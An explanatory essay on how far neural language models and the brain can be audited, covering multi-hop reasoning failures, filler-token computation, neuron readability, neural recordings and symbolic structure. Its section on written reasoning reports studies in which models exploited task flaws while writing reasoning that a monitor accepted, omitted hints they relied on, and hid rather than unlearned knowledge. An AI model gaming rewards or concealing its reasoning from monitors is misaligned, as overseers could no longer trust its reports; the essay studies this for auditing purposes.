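*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) investigates such failures in a small eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on invented facts. The model saw every fact on its own during training, but only some facts, here called practised facts, also appeared in two-fact questions. The model eventually learned to answer new questions when the second fact was practised, even if the first was not. When the second fact was unpractised, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued.

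The logit lens showed strong evidence of the bridge entity by layer 5, so the first step was not the problem. The researchers also replaced the bridge entity's vector with the same entity's vector from a different fact. As the model trained further, this swap changed its answers less often, and the model's accuracy on new questions rose at about the same time. The model had apparently learned to represent an entity in much the same way whichever fact it came from.

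The failure arose in the upper layers. When a question needs only one fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers just convert it into output, so the upper layers never learn to look up an unpractised fact from the vector for a bridge entity. A knowledge base doesn't have this problem, because it stores each fact once and the engine can use it at any point in a chain. Zhang and colleagues largely fixed the failure by running the hidden states through the same layers twice, so that the layers that looked up the first fact could also look up the second.

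Decoding a bridge entity therefore doesn't guarantee that the next step took place, but it can help locate a fault. If the bridge entity is correct and the answer is wrong, the problem probably lies after the first step. It's hard to know how often large models fail for the same reason, since their training on ordinary text is far more varied. However, Pan and colleagues report a similar pattern in LLaMA-2 models, which reliably recalled the bridge entity but often failed to apply it to the second fact.

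### Computation behind a row of dots

Brauer and colleagues studied a case in which the visible text contains no reasoning. They asked two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" They inserted filler, such as a row of dots or numbers counting up from one, between the question and the answer.

The filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The gain was much smaller for sums of two facts, where DeepSeek V3 went from 21% to 24%. Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet helped about equally, but scrambled sequences helped less.

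When the models were asked for the sum of two atomic numbers, the logit lens showed the first number in the hidden states of the early dots and the second in those of later dots. The total appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When a model got the sum wrong, both numbers were usually still there but the total was missing. An auditor could tell that the model had retrieved both numbers but failed to add them.

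To check that the model used these numbers, the researchers copied the stored contents of the dots from one question into another. With 100 dots on a simpler task, this raised the first question's answer from 96th to 11th among the candidate answers to the second, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. In the two-fact sums, they could change one number without the other. Copying only the 12 positions where the first number was most readable had 93% of the effect of copying all the dots, while copying the other 41 had little effect.

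An auditor wouldn't normally know which numbers to look for, so Brauer and colleagues also built a method that works without that information. It collects the 50 strongest decoded tokens for each question and uses a second language model, the judge, to guess what the first was computing. The better of the two judges tested recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases, depending on the task and model. The judge wasn't given the question, but it used related words in the list, such as the names of elements. When the researchers removed those words from DeepSeek V3's lists for the two-fact sums, the judge's success rate fell from 82% to 36%.

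These figures come from questions the models answered correctly, on tasks the researchers chose because each step has a name or a number. A step such as weighing two vague considerations might not correspond to any token. The tests also didn't cover models that conceal their reasoning. The method needs access to all of a model's hidden states, which outsiders don't have for closed models. Brauer and colleagues still show that auditors can partly check a computation that leaves no trace in the text.

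### How readable are single neurons?

Lindsey and colleagues built their imitation because single neurons seemed too hard to read. Several researchers argued in late 2026 that this view was too pessimistic. That October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% had two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

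Part of the difference comes from what researchers count as a single function. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think them unrelated. Cammarata calls the estimates preliminary and notes that they depend on the threshold for weak activity.

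In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what those neurons add to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 responds to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The two inputs have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. The researchers found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but most of those neurons represented related concepts.

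In November, Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works, published more detailed measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, though the comparison was with random text, a fairly easy test. The researchers also found some neurons that really were polysemantic, as some neurons in the brain are.

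*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models. Within a family of models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about 20 times as many. An auditor would therefore have more to read in a larger model, even if every neuron had a clear label.

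The auditor would still have to find out which neurons influenced which, and whether the answer depended on them. Work by Arora and colleagues on cities and states suggests that this is possible for a short chain. The late-2026 claims about readability mostly concern single neurons or the direct connections between them, so they make the search for longer chains more promising but don't show that it will succeed.

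### Written reasoning as an audit trail

Many people would look first at the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, because it is in ordinary language, already in order, and readable without access to hidden states. Long problems also require the model to write down some intermediate results, because it can compute only a limited number of steps in one pass but can use what it has written in the next.

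Brauer and colleagues found some direct evidence that the steps DeepSeek V3 writes when solving a system of equations seem to match a real sequence of computation. Each intermediate value appeared in the hidden states just before the model wrote it. When dots replaced the written steps, the values were spread over the dots, in a pattern closer to the model's ordinary single pass. The comparison covers 500 examples of one type of problem, and the researchers describe it as a visual summary, so it is weak evidence about reasoning in general.

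Other evidence gives less reason to trust the reasoning that models write out. In a 2025 study summarised by Brauer and colleagues, Chen and colleagues put hints into prompts and checked whether models that relied on a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. In some settings the models did so less than 20% of the time, though the rate was substantially higher in others. Arcuschin and colleagues found the same year that models sometimes settle on an answer and then justify it, even when the prompt contains no hint.

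A model can also work out its words in a different order from the one in which it writes them. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse ending in "grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Changing those features at that point changed the rhyme. The researchers found this kind of planning in about half of the poems they examined. A model that can choose the end of a line before writing the beginning might also choose an answer before writing the reasons, though the poems don't show this.

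Training can make a model's written reasoning a worse record of what it did. If developers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by taking just as many without mentioning them. Anyone who counted only the admissions would think the penalty had worked in either case.

In a 2025 experiment, Baker and colleagues trained models under strong pressure to satisfy a monitor that read their reasoning. The models learned to exploit flaws in their tasks while writing reasoning that the monitor accepted. This suggests that trying to make a language model's written reasoning look better can make it less faithful. An ordinary inference engine faces no such pressure, because it is not rewarded for how its trace looks.

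A model's written reasoning may still be useful for catching misbehaviour. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that when a task is too hard for a model to do without written reasoning, the model struggles to evade a monitor unless it gets significant help. They proposed judging written reasoning by whether a monitor can use it, even if it isn't a full account of the computation. That standard seems right for catching a model that is planning to cheat. It is not enough for an auditor who needs to know which premise a conclusion rests on, because a single omitted hint may be that premise.

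The dots also limit how much an auditor can infer from innocent text, because a model can do useful work while writing filler that contains no information about that work. Kimi K2.5 was trained to reason in writing. When researchers told it not to reason in words, it produced its own filler in 71% of attempts. On those attempts, its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% without filler to 39.2% with dots and 45.8% with counting.

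### Both kinds of evidence on the five tests

| Test | Steps recovered from vectors | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Divides into steps | Sometimes, but researchers draw the boundaries | On the page, but the computation may divide differently |
| A checker can judge each step alone | If the step has a name or a number | Usually, with human labour or a formal tool |
| Faithful | Partly, where interventions confirm it | Varies by task, and training can reduce it |
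| Leads back to premises | To the prompt, but not to the source of a stored fact | Only as far as the text discloses them |
| Local repair | Not reliably | Can correct one answer, but not the model |

The fourth test exposes a gap in even the best attribution graph. In the Dallas case, an auditor can trace "Austin" back to "Texas" and "Dallas". But if the auditor asks why the model treats Austin as the capital of Texas, the graph leads only to the model's learned connections. It doesn't show which documents the model learned the fact from, or whether they were reliable. A knowledge base, by contrast, can record who entered a fact and when. Written reasoning may name a source, but the model could have added it after reaching its answer.

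Repair is even harder. Engineers can edit a fact in a language model, but Pan and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Ju and colleagues in which such edits often failed on questions that combined several facts. The model had kept a direct link from the first entity to the final answer, so it could answer without using the edited fact. This is the same problem as deleting one derivation of "truck 43 needs oil" while another remains, except that nobody has a complete list of the language model's derivations.

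Removing knowledge altogether is similarly difficult. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested methods meant to make a model "unlearn" hazardous information and found that most of them appeared to hide it instead. Looking at neurons helped show how, and in other experiments it helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models after further training. Reading the vectors can therefore already help people discover that a repair has failed, even when they can't learn from it how to make one that works.

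## How the brain encodes concepts

In 2016, much of the appeal of vectors for Summers-Stay and colleagues was that vectors resemble the brain. The evidence for this resemblance came mostly from psychology and brain imaging at the time. Neuroscientists have since recorded from hundreds of individual neurons while people listened to speech, which allows a much closer comparison.

### Three senses of neural plausibility

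A model can resemble the brain in how it encodes concepts, in the operations it performs on them, or in how it learns them. One kind of resemblance doesn't guarantee another. For example, a word2vec vector may resemble a pattern of activity over neurons, but word2vec learned its vectors from far more words than anyone hears in a lifetime.

The argument from the brain's slow, parallel activity was about the brain's operations, whereas the 2016 evidence from memory and imaging was about how it codes concepts. A neuron takes several milliseconds to respond to its inputs, so a person who recognises a truck in half a second can't have gone through more than about a hundred neural steps in a row. An inference engine may try thousands of rules one after another to answer a single question. Such an engine is therefore a poor model of quick recognition, but the argument is weaker for problems that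 people work on for several minutes.

Most of the newer evidence is also about coding.

### Hinton's argument from memory

Hinton made the case for distributed representations in a 1984 technical report, two years before his chapter with McClelland and Rumelhart. He argued that the best psychological evidence for these representations was that their strengths and weaknesses match those of people.

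One strength is recall from a partial cue. When a network stores a memory, it strengthens the connections between units that are active together. If part of the pattern later becomes active, those connections activate the rest. Similarly, someone who remembers only that a film had a shark and a police chief can recall *Jaws* without knowing where to look it up. Another strength is generalisation, as when the network that learned about chimpanzees and onions also changed its estimate for gorillas.

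Distributed patterns are weakest at holding many arbitrary associations at once. Because the patterns share units, storing one disturbs the others. This helps when similar things behave alike, but a list of phone numbers has no such regularity. People also find such lists hard to remember, whereas a knowledge base stores a thousand phone numbers as easily as a thousand facts about apes.

The argument is suggestive but indirect. In 1981 McClelland described a network with a separate unit for each member of two fictional gangs. It could find a person from a partial description and guess a missing detail from similar people, so a localist network can have at least some of the strengths of a distributed one. People's trouble with phone numbers might also come from limited attention, regardless of how the brain stores memories.

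### Brain imaging

The main imaging evidence in the 2016 paper was a study by Huth, Nishimoto, Vu and Gallant (2012). Five people watched two hours of film clips while a scanner tracked blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity. The researchers labelled the objects and actions in the clips using WordNet, a hand-built database that links words by relations such as "is a kind of". Counting the broader classes, there were 1,705 categories. For each voxel, a block of brain a few millimetres across, the researchers estimated how much each category raised or lowered the signal.

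The responses changed gradually across much of the cortex, and related categories tended to affect the same voxels. If every category had its own small region, most voxels would have responded to only a few categories. Four dimensions were similar across the participants, and the first mainly separated things that move from things that don't. The encoding looks more like a continuous space than a list of separate identifiers.

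But a voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. If a voxel responds moderately to dogs, cars and houses, its neurons might all respond moderately to all three, or each might respond to only one. Imaging can't distinguish these cases. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, note that neighbouring neurons in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, typically respond to unrelated things. Imaging would therefore miss even very selective neurons there.

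Imaging remains useful for broad comparisons. Chen et al. (2026), in *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations*, scanned people who read stories in English and Chinese. The maps of meaning were largely the same in both languages but differed systematically in the details.

### Word meanings in single neurons

Researchers can record from single human neurons only when a patient needs electrodes in the brain for medical reasons, usually to treat epilepsy or a movement disorder. Surgeons decide where the electrodes go, and there are few such patients.

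Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, recorded 133 neurons in the left prefrontal cortex of ten people undergoing awake brain surgery. Each person listened to about 130 sentences containing about 460 different words. The researchers used word embeddings of 300 numbers each to sort the words into nine groups, such as food, animals and actions.

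Only 19 of the neurons, or 14%, responded selectively to any group of words, and 16 of those responded to just one group. A classifier using the combined activity of the selective neurons guessed the group of an unfamiliar word correctly 31% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. In three more patients, recorded with a different type of electrode, 29 of 154 neurons were selective.

To compare the neurons with the embeddings more directly, Jamali and colleagues fitted a regression for each of the 133 neurons. Leaving out the constant term, it has the form

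response ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₃₀₀v₃₀₀

where the v's are the numbers in a word's embedding and the w's are the neuron's weights. Together, the weights place every word in a "neural" space. The researchers then tested whether words that are close in the embedding space are also close in the neural one. Across 258,121 pairs of words, the correlation was 0.04. It was 0.17 when they used the neurons' raw activity, and 0.21 in the three extra patients.

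These correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation, and one of 0.04 for less than 0.2%. Still, their small size isn't strong evidence against a vector-like code, because single neurons are noisy and 133 of them are a tiny sample of the brain.

The responses also depended on context. On a scale where 1 means responding to one group only, the average selectivity of nine selective neurons fell from 0.34 to 0.19 when the same words came in random order. The neurons' responses differed more between "sun" and "son" than between words that sound different but belong to the same group, such as "son" and "dad", so they reflected something about meaning, not just sound.

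Franch and colleagues (2026) looked for a vector-like code in the hippocampus by recording hundreds of neurons while people listened to stories. According to *The neural code for semantics during language comprehension*, the abstract of a talk on this research, the neural patterns matched context-sensitive language models such as BERT better than they matched word2vec. The 2016 system's word2vec embeddings were therefore a relatively poor match for this part of the brain, because word2vec gives "bank" the same vector whether it means the side of a river or a financial institution.

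In the hippocampus, words very close in meaning also seemed to sometimes have patterns further apart than expected from their similarity, which might help the brain avoid confusing them. The same arrangement would help a clean-up memory, since similar items are the hardest to tell apart.

### The same distances with different neurons

In *Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations*, Yan, Chavez and colleagues (2026) recorded neural activity in the hippocampus of four patients fluent in English and Spanish. The patients listened to stories, read phrases aloud and held conversations in both languages. Most neurons responded differently to a word and its translation, but the distances between the neural representations of words were similar in the two languages.

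A made-up example with two neurons shows how this can happen. The numbers are spikes per second:

| Word | Neurons 1 and 2 in English | Neurons 1 and 2 in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Cat / gato | 10, 0 | 16, 18 |
| Chicken / pollo | 10, 10 | 8, 24 |
| Bread / pan | 0, 10 | 2, 16 |

In English, the first neuron responds to animals and the second to food, but in Spanish neither neuron has such a clear meaning. In both languages, "chicken" is 10 units from "cat" and 10 from "bread", and "cat" is about 14 from "bread". The Spanish pattern is the English one rotated and shifted. To identify animal words, another part of the brain would have to combine the two neurons' responses differently in each language. Yan, Chavez and colleagues suggest that this helps keep the languages from interfering with each other.

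A few neurons responded similarly to translations such as "earth" and "tierra", but Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages* reports that the shared geometry remained when the researchers left those neurons out. The study covered only four patients and one pair of languages, so it is too early to say how general the result is.

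Zhu and colleagues tested whether the arithmetic that takes word2vec from "king" to "queen" also works on neural activity. If it does, pairs of words such as these should form a parallelogram:

girl − boy ≈ queen − king

Researchers recorded neurons in three brain regions while people listened to podcasts, and found consistent directions in neural activity for fifteen kinds of analogy, including gender, number and opposites. For pronouns, changing case and number in either order led to about the same neural activity. For example, "I" can become "us" through "me", by changing the case first, or through "we", by changing the number first.

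The neurons most involved in one kind of analogy were less involved in others, so even this vector-like structure was partly specialised. The structure also doesn't show that people use parallelograms to think of analogies. Peterson and colleagues reported in 2020 that simpler similarity judgements often explain people's own analogies better than parallelograms do.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated words

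If the brain's code is distributed, a single neuron should help encode many concepts. *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan and Hayden, 2026) describes a study of 498 neurons in 15 people with epilepsy, who listened to 47 minutes of storytelling podcasts (7,346 words).

The researchers broke the neurons' activity down into 13 shared patterns and examined the words most strongly associated with each. Those words were closer in meaning than chance would predict for only one pattern, about as far apart as random words for eight, and even further apart for four. Many individual neurons also responded most strongly to words that were unusually far apart in meaning.

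Another way to test for a distributed code is to measure how selective each neuron is. One common measure is

sparseness = 1 − (mean response)² / (mean squared response)

The score is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every word and almost 1 for a neuron that responds to only one word in thousands. The average in this study was 0.37. A neuron that responded equally to some words and not at all to the rest would get that score if it responded to about 63% of them. Scores varied widely between neurons, with a standard deviation of 0.31.

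Yan and Hayden compared these neurons with simulated ones that responded to very few concepts. The distances between real neural patterns correlated with distances in GPT-2, an early language model, and the correlation rose as the researchers included more neurons. The correlation stayed near zero for the simulated neurons.

Some of this evidence is indirect. The maps of individual neurons' preferences cover 50,000 nouns, most of which the patients never heard. The researchers predicted the responses to those unheard nouns with a regression on GPT-2's embeddings, which could make a neuron appear to respond more broadly than it does. They got the same results with a method that favours sparse solutions, which reduces this worry, but the responses were still predicted rather than measured. The studies of stories, bilingual speakers and unrelated words also come from overlapping teams at Baylor,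 so they are not fully independent.

The neurons' preferences changed from one story to another in all 15 patients. The distances between nouns were partly preserved, with an average correlation of 0.21 between stories, compared with about zero for mismatched words. A label based on a neuron's activity in one story could therefore be wrong for the next.

### Concept cells

Other neurons in the same part of the brain, called concept cells, are much easier to label. A concept cell responds to one person, place or thing across very different pictures, and can also respond to the written and spoken name. The best-known example responded to photographs of Jennifer Aniston. A concept cell looks much more like a localist unit than like one of the 300 numbers in a word2vec embedding.

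Some concept cells respond to more than one thing, and those things are often related. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe a neuron that responded to Aniston and to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, but not to other members of the cast. Another responded to the inside and outside of an airplane and to Leslie Nielsen, the star of the film *Airplane!* They interpret these combinations as associations from the patient's own experience. In an experiment that paired unrelated pictures, neurons that had responded to only one picture in a pair began to respond to the other as well.

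Context seems to affect these cells very little. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) told patients two stories about the same person or place. While patients were learning the stories, 97% of the neurons that responded to that person or place responded in the same way in both, and during recall all of them did. Fewer than 1% of the other neurons responded to a particular person or place in only one of the stories. Similarly, *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* (2024) reports that cells selective for a noun became active again when patients read a pronoun that referred to it.

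These results seem to conflict with the podcast study, in which neurons changed their preferences between stories. How researchers choose neurons may partly explain the difference. Studies of concept cells usually look for neurons that respond strongly and clearly to particular pictures, while the podcast study analysed a much broader sample. Yan and Hayden also suggest that isolated pictures encourage the brain to use dedicated neurons, and that fast-moving speech with thousands of words favours a mixed code.

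Another possibility is that different neurons handle the concept and its context. *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2026) reports that distinct groups of neurons act together to support memories of an item in its context. If so, some neurons could keep a stable meaning while others change with the situation.

### All or none, or by degree

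If concept cells work like the symbols in a knowledge base, a cell for Jennifer Aniston should respond only to her, not even to people who are similar to her. If their responses are graded, the cell's response should weaken gradually as pictures become less related to her.

The preprint *Semantic Tuning of Single Neurons in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* describes a 2025 experiment designed to settle this. A program analysed each neuron's activity in real time and, when a picture produced a response, chose new pictures according to how similar they were in meaning to that one. The responses followed "tuning curves", weakening as the meaning became more distant. The curves were steepest in the hippocampus, where the responces came closest to all-or-none. Across the population, continuous vectors described the activity better than categories or networks of linked concepts did.

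Rey, Gori and colleagues found instead that most neurons in the medial temporal lobe coded a person's identity in a nearly binary way, and that the responses didn't distinguish between pictures of the same person. The two findings may be partly compatible. A neuron could respond equally to every photograph of Aniston and still respond weakly to people or things related to her. The strength of its response would then vary with meaning but not with appearance.

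Researchers also dispute whether some of these neurons code meaning at all. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons*, recorded 3,581 neurons from 19 patients and found that some responded to groups of faces with similar visual features, whether or not the patients knew them. On this account, a neuron might respond to two actors because they look alike, not because they appeared in the same film.

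Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the experiment showed each face only once and counted a response if it was two standard deviations above the baseline. With normally distributed noise, about 2% of measurements would pass that threshold by chance. They add that the neurons took 438 milliseconds to respond to individual people, which seems too slow for visual perception. The objections are reasonable, though Quian Quiroga is not a neutral judge because he led much of the research that established concept cells. A stronger test would show each face many times and use faces that look alike but have no connection in the patient's memory.

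### Sparse coding as a middle case

Even a very selective neuron need not be the only one that responds to its concept. Quian Quiroga's *Gnostic cells in the 21st century* connects concept cells with older proposals for neurons dedicated to a single concept, including the "grandmother cell", which would represent a person's grandmother. If only one neuron in the brain responded to Jennifer Aniston, researchers who record from a few dozen neurons would almost certainly never find it. They do find such cells, which suggests that many neurons respond to each familiar concept.

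In a sparse code, each concept activates a small share of the neurons, and each neuron can take part in several concepts. Yan and Hayden simulated concept cells with between 0.2% and 1% of neurons active for a concept, a range that comes from earlier research. Suppose a region has a million neurons and 0.5% of them are active for each concept. Every concept then has 5,000 neurons. If the brain assigned them at random, two concepts would share on average

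5,000 × 5,000 / 1,000,000 = 25 neurons

or 0.5% of each group. If half of all neurons were active for each concept, two concepts would share half of their neurons. A sparse code is still distributed, but changing the connections of one concept would barely affect most others, which would make it easier to repair than the network that learned about apes. The price is that less of what the brain learns about one concept carries over to similar ones, unless their groups overlap by more than chance.

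Arruda and Quian Quiroga propose that the hippocampus uses sparse codes to link arbitrary things quickly, such as a friend and the café where you met, and that the neocortex holds ordered categories in more distributed patterns. Hinton had said that distributed representations struggle with such arbitrary associations. Using both kinds of code could give the brain some of the advantages of each.

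Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, found signs of both in the same recordings. They showed 25 patients 100 pictures, ten from each of ten categories, and recorded 4,917 units, each a single neuron or a few that the electrode couldn't separate. Only 785 units clearly responded to any picture. Of the responsive units in the hippocampus, 57% responded to just one picture.

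That sounds close to a localist code, but the test had only 100 pictures. If a person knows 20,000 concepts, a neuron that responds to 1% of them responds to 200. Reber and colleagues also found that pictures from the same category produced more similar patterns across all the units together. Grouping the hippocampal patterns by similarity almost perfectly recovered the original ten categories and largely separated natural things from man-made ones.

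The units that hadn't clearly responded to any picture showed the same tendency. Changes in their firing that were too small to pass a strict test for responses still carried information about categories. Someone who looked only at the strongest responses would see a set of labelled units and miss a distributed pattern in the rest.

### How much a match with word vectors proves

In *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) argue that large language models and the brain have arrived at a similar format for representing language, whose basic unit is a pattern over many neurons. They note that if a regression can predict neural activity from a model's embeddings, the model has captured some features of language that the brain also encodes. They caution that this doesn't show that the brain has the same architecture or uses the same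 algorithm.

Matching distances are not enough to support even the claim about format. In the made-up bilingual example, each neuron had a clear meaning in English and a mixed one in Spanish, yet the distances were identical. A regression can also miss this difference, because its weights can rotate one pattern into the other. Researchers therefore have to examine individual neurons to learn whether their meanings are separate or mixed, as Yan and Hayden did.

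A match does count against the strictest kind of localist code. Suppose "cat", "chicken" and "bread" each had a neuron of their own:

```
cat       (10,  0,  0)
chicken   ( 0, 10,  0)
bread     ( 0,  0, 10)
```

Every pair would be about 14 units apart, so the distances would not indicate which words were similar. This is probably why the simulated concept cells failed to match GPT-2. Real concept cells might match it better, because a cell that responds weakly to related concepts would bring their patterns closer together. The simulation is better evidence against one neuron per concept than against concept cells in general.

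A match with embeddings also doesn't rule out other descriptions of the same information. Jamali and colleagues found that their neural data also correlated with similarity in WordNet, an explicit network of named relations (r = −0.76, meaning that more similar words produced smaller differences in activity). This figure isn't directly comparable with the much smaller ones for embeddings unless the analyses grouped the word pairs in the same way. Word vectors and WordNet both group cats with dogs, so a brain that does the same will resemble both.

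Word vectors can even have units that look like concept cells. Haga, Oseki and Fukai (2025), in *A unified neural representation model for spatial and conceptual computations*, learned 300-number vectors for 9,376 words from English Wikipedia. Their method starts with a table of how much more often one word follows soon after another than chance would predict, and replaces any negative entries with zero. It then finds two vectors for each word, x and w, so that

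x(first word) · w(second word) ≈ the entry for that pair

Haga and colleagues used statistics similar to those behind ordinary word embeddings, but they allowed no negative numbers and pushed the units either to vary independently or to be rarely active. Many units then responded mainly to words from one topic, so a person could call one a "game cell" and another a "president cell". More units were specific to a concept than in standard word embeddings.

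The vectors could still solve analogies by switching only a few units. A vector space can therefore have readable units and still be useful, at least in a model of this size. Nastase and colleagues likewise suggest adding sparsity to language models as one way to reconcile them with concept cells.

The 2016 judgement about coding holds up fairly well. Unlike arbitrary identifiers, neural patterns reflect similarity in meaning. But the brain's code seems to range from dense and mixed to sparse and easy to label, so a distributed code can be readable.

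### Operations and learning

There is less evidence about what the brain does with these patterns. *Attention is all you need (in the brain)* reports that hippocampal neurons' response to a word resembled a weighted sum of the pattern for that word and the patterns for the words that gave it context. The weights correlated with those that a language model's attention mechanism gave to the same words. This is evidence for a vector operation that adjusts a word's meaning, but not for one that derives new facts.

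Neurons also carry information about how words fit together. *Mapping the neuronal building blocks of human language with language models* reports that while people spoke, some of the recorded neurons represented grammatical relationships between words and others tracked the structure of the whole sentence. A system needs this kind of information to distinguish "the truck needs oil" from "the oil needs a truck", but the recordings don't show how the brain binds each word to its role.

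The resemblance is weakest for learning. Nastase and colleagues acknowledge that language models differ substantially from the brain in their learning rule, objective and training data. Concept cells can form a new association within a single experiment, whereas word2vec and language models build their vectors gradually from enormous amounts of text. A knowledge base can also store a new association at once, but only because somebody enters it as a separate fact.

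The patients in these studies listened, read, spoke or looked at pictures. They did not have to work out, for example, that a wrecker truck needs oil because its engine has pistons, so the recordings offer little direct evidence about how the brain gets from one step of an argument to the next.

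## Whether likeness to the brain rules out explicit symbols

Recordings from people who listen, read or look at pictures show how the brain codes concepts, but an auditor cares about how it reasons with them. The trade-off that Summers-Stay and colleagues described in 2016 involves both. Stated as an argument, it has three premises:

1. The brain codes concepts in distributed patterns.
2. A machine that codes them in the same way gains something worth having.
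3. Codes of this kind leave no record of the steps of reasoning.

If all three are true, making a machine more like a brain also makes it harder to audit. Summers-Stay and colleagues didn't draw this conclusion, since they expected later systems to carry out deduction on the vectors themselves. The strict version of the claim is still worth testing because, if it is true, no one could build a machine that is both brain-like and auditable.

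Research on neurons broadly supports the claim that the brain uses distributed coding, although some neurons are selective enough to label. But the argument also depends on the brain reasoning without explicit symbols, and distributed coding doesn't settle whether it does.

### Thoughts made of parts

Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), call this property of thought systematicity. They contrast it with learning a language from an enormous phrase book, which could teach a tourist to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. A native speaker who can say one can always say the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain systematicity by arguing that the thoughts about John and the girl contain the same parts in different positions,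 much as the facts (loves John girl) and (loves girl John) do in a knowledge base.

They argue that inference is systematic too. Someone who concludes that it is raining from "it is raining, cold and dark" will also draw that conclusion from "it is raining and cold". A program with a single rule covering every statement of the form "A and B" makes both inferences automatically. A network with a separate unit for each whole statement could learn one without the other.

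This leads to a dilemma for anyone who models the mind as a network. If the network's states have no parts, a designer could still give it a unit for "the girl loves John" whenever it has one for "John loves the girl", but would then have to explain why nature builds only networks like that. If the states do have parts, and the network processes the states according to how those parts are arranged, the network is, Fodor and Pylyshyn argue, just the hardware on which a symbol system runs.

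Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that an ordinary computer is also a network of elements that pass on excitation and switch at thresholds. An engineer who measured the currents in one would find activity across most of the machine at every memory access, even while it ran a program that handled discrete symbols. If the brain is hardware of this kind, it can have distributed patterns and still reason with symbols.

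They give the same reply to the argument that the brain has time for only about a hundred neural steps in half a second. The limit applies to the hardware, and a symbolic program can run many steps in parallel. They conclude that the limit "excludes nothing", which seems too strong, because it would still count against a theory of quick recognition that needs thousands of steps, each dependent on the last.

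Symbols don't guarantee a complete trace either. Fodor and Pylyshyn note that a symbolic machine must represent its data explicitly, but its rules can be wired into the hardware. If the brain were such a machine, a perfect recording of its activity might show "truck 43 has pistons" followed by "truck 43 needs oil", with no explicit rule connecting them.

*Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* reports that a pronoun reactivates the single neurons that respond to its noun. The pronoun may be acting as a variable that takes on a value, which is an operation that reasoning needs, or it may only remind readers of the person by association. A better test of reasoning would be whether the neurons for a concept respond when the text never mentions it and the reader has to derive it.

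### Structure inside a single vector

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, replied to Fodor and Pylyshyn that distributed patterns can have parts. To represent "John loves the girl", his proposed code uses the tensor product to bind "John" to the role of lover and "the girl" to the role of loved one, then adds the results. The sum for "the girl loves John" is different, although both sums use the same vectors for John and the girl.

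Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that such a sum does not actually contain its parts. When a computer stores a sentence about John, it stores a symbol for John that can have effects of its own. No part of Smolensky's vector is a symbol for John, so they argued that the vector for John can't cause anything and can't explain why thought is systematic.

The disagreement was hard to test until ordinary networks became good at tasks that seem to need symbols. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, examined whether such networks learn codes like Smolensky's without anyone designing them to. Their method approximates a network's vector with one equation:

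E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Each f stands for an item, such as a word or number, each r for its role, and ⊗ for the tensor product. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the sum. The researchers fitted the equation to a network's vectors, then replaced those vectors with the equation's to see whether the network still gave the right answers.

They did this for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, Python code and grammar. With suitable roles, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own on every task. A version that recorded which items were present but not their roles did worse on all six.

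The researchers could also edit the structure. For −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the equation's vector for "3 in this position" and added the one for "8 in this position". This should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. In another test, they moved an adjective from a sentence's object to its subject, and the model behaved as if it had read the altered sentence. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

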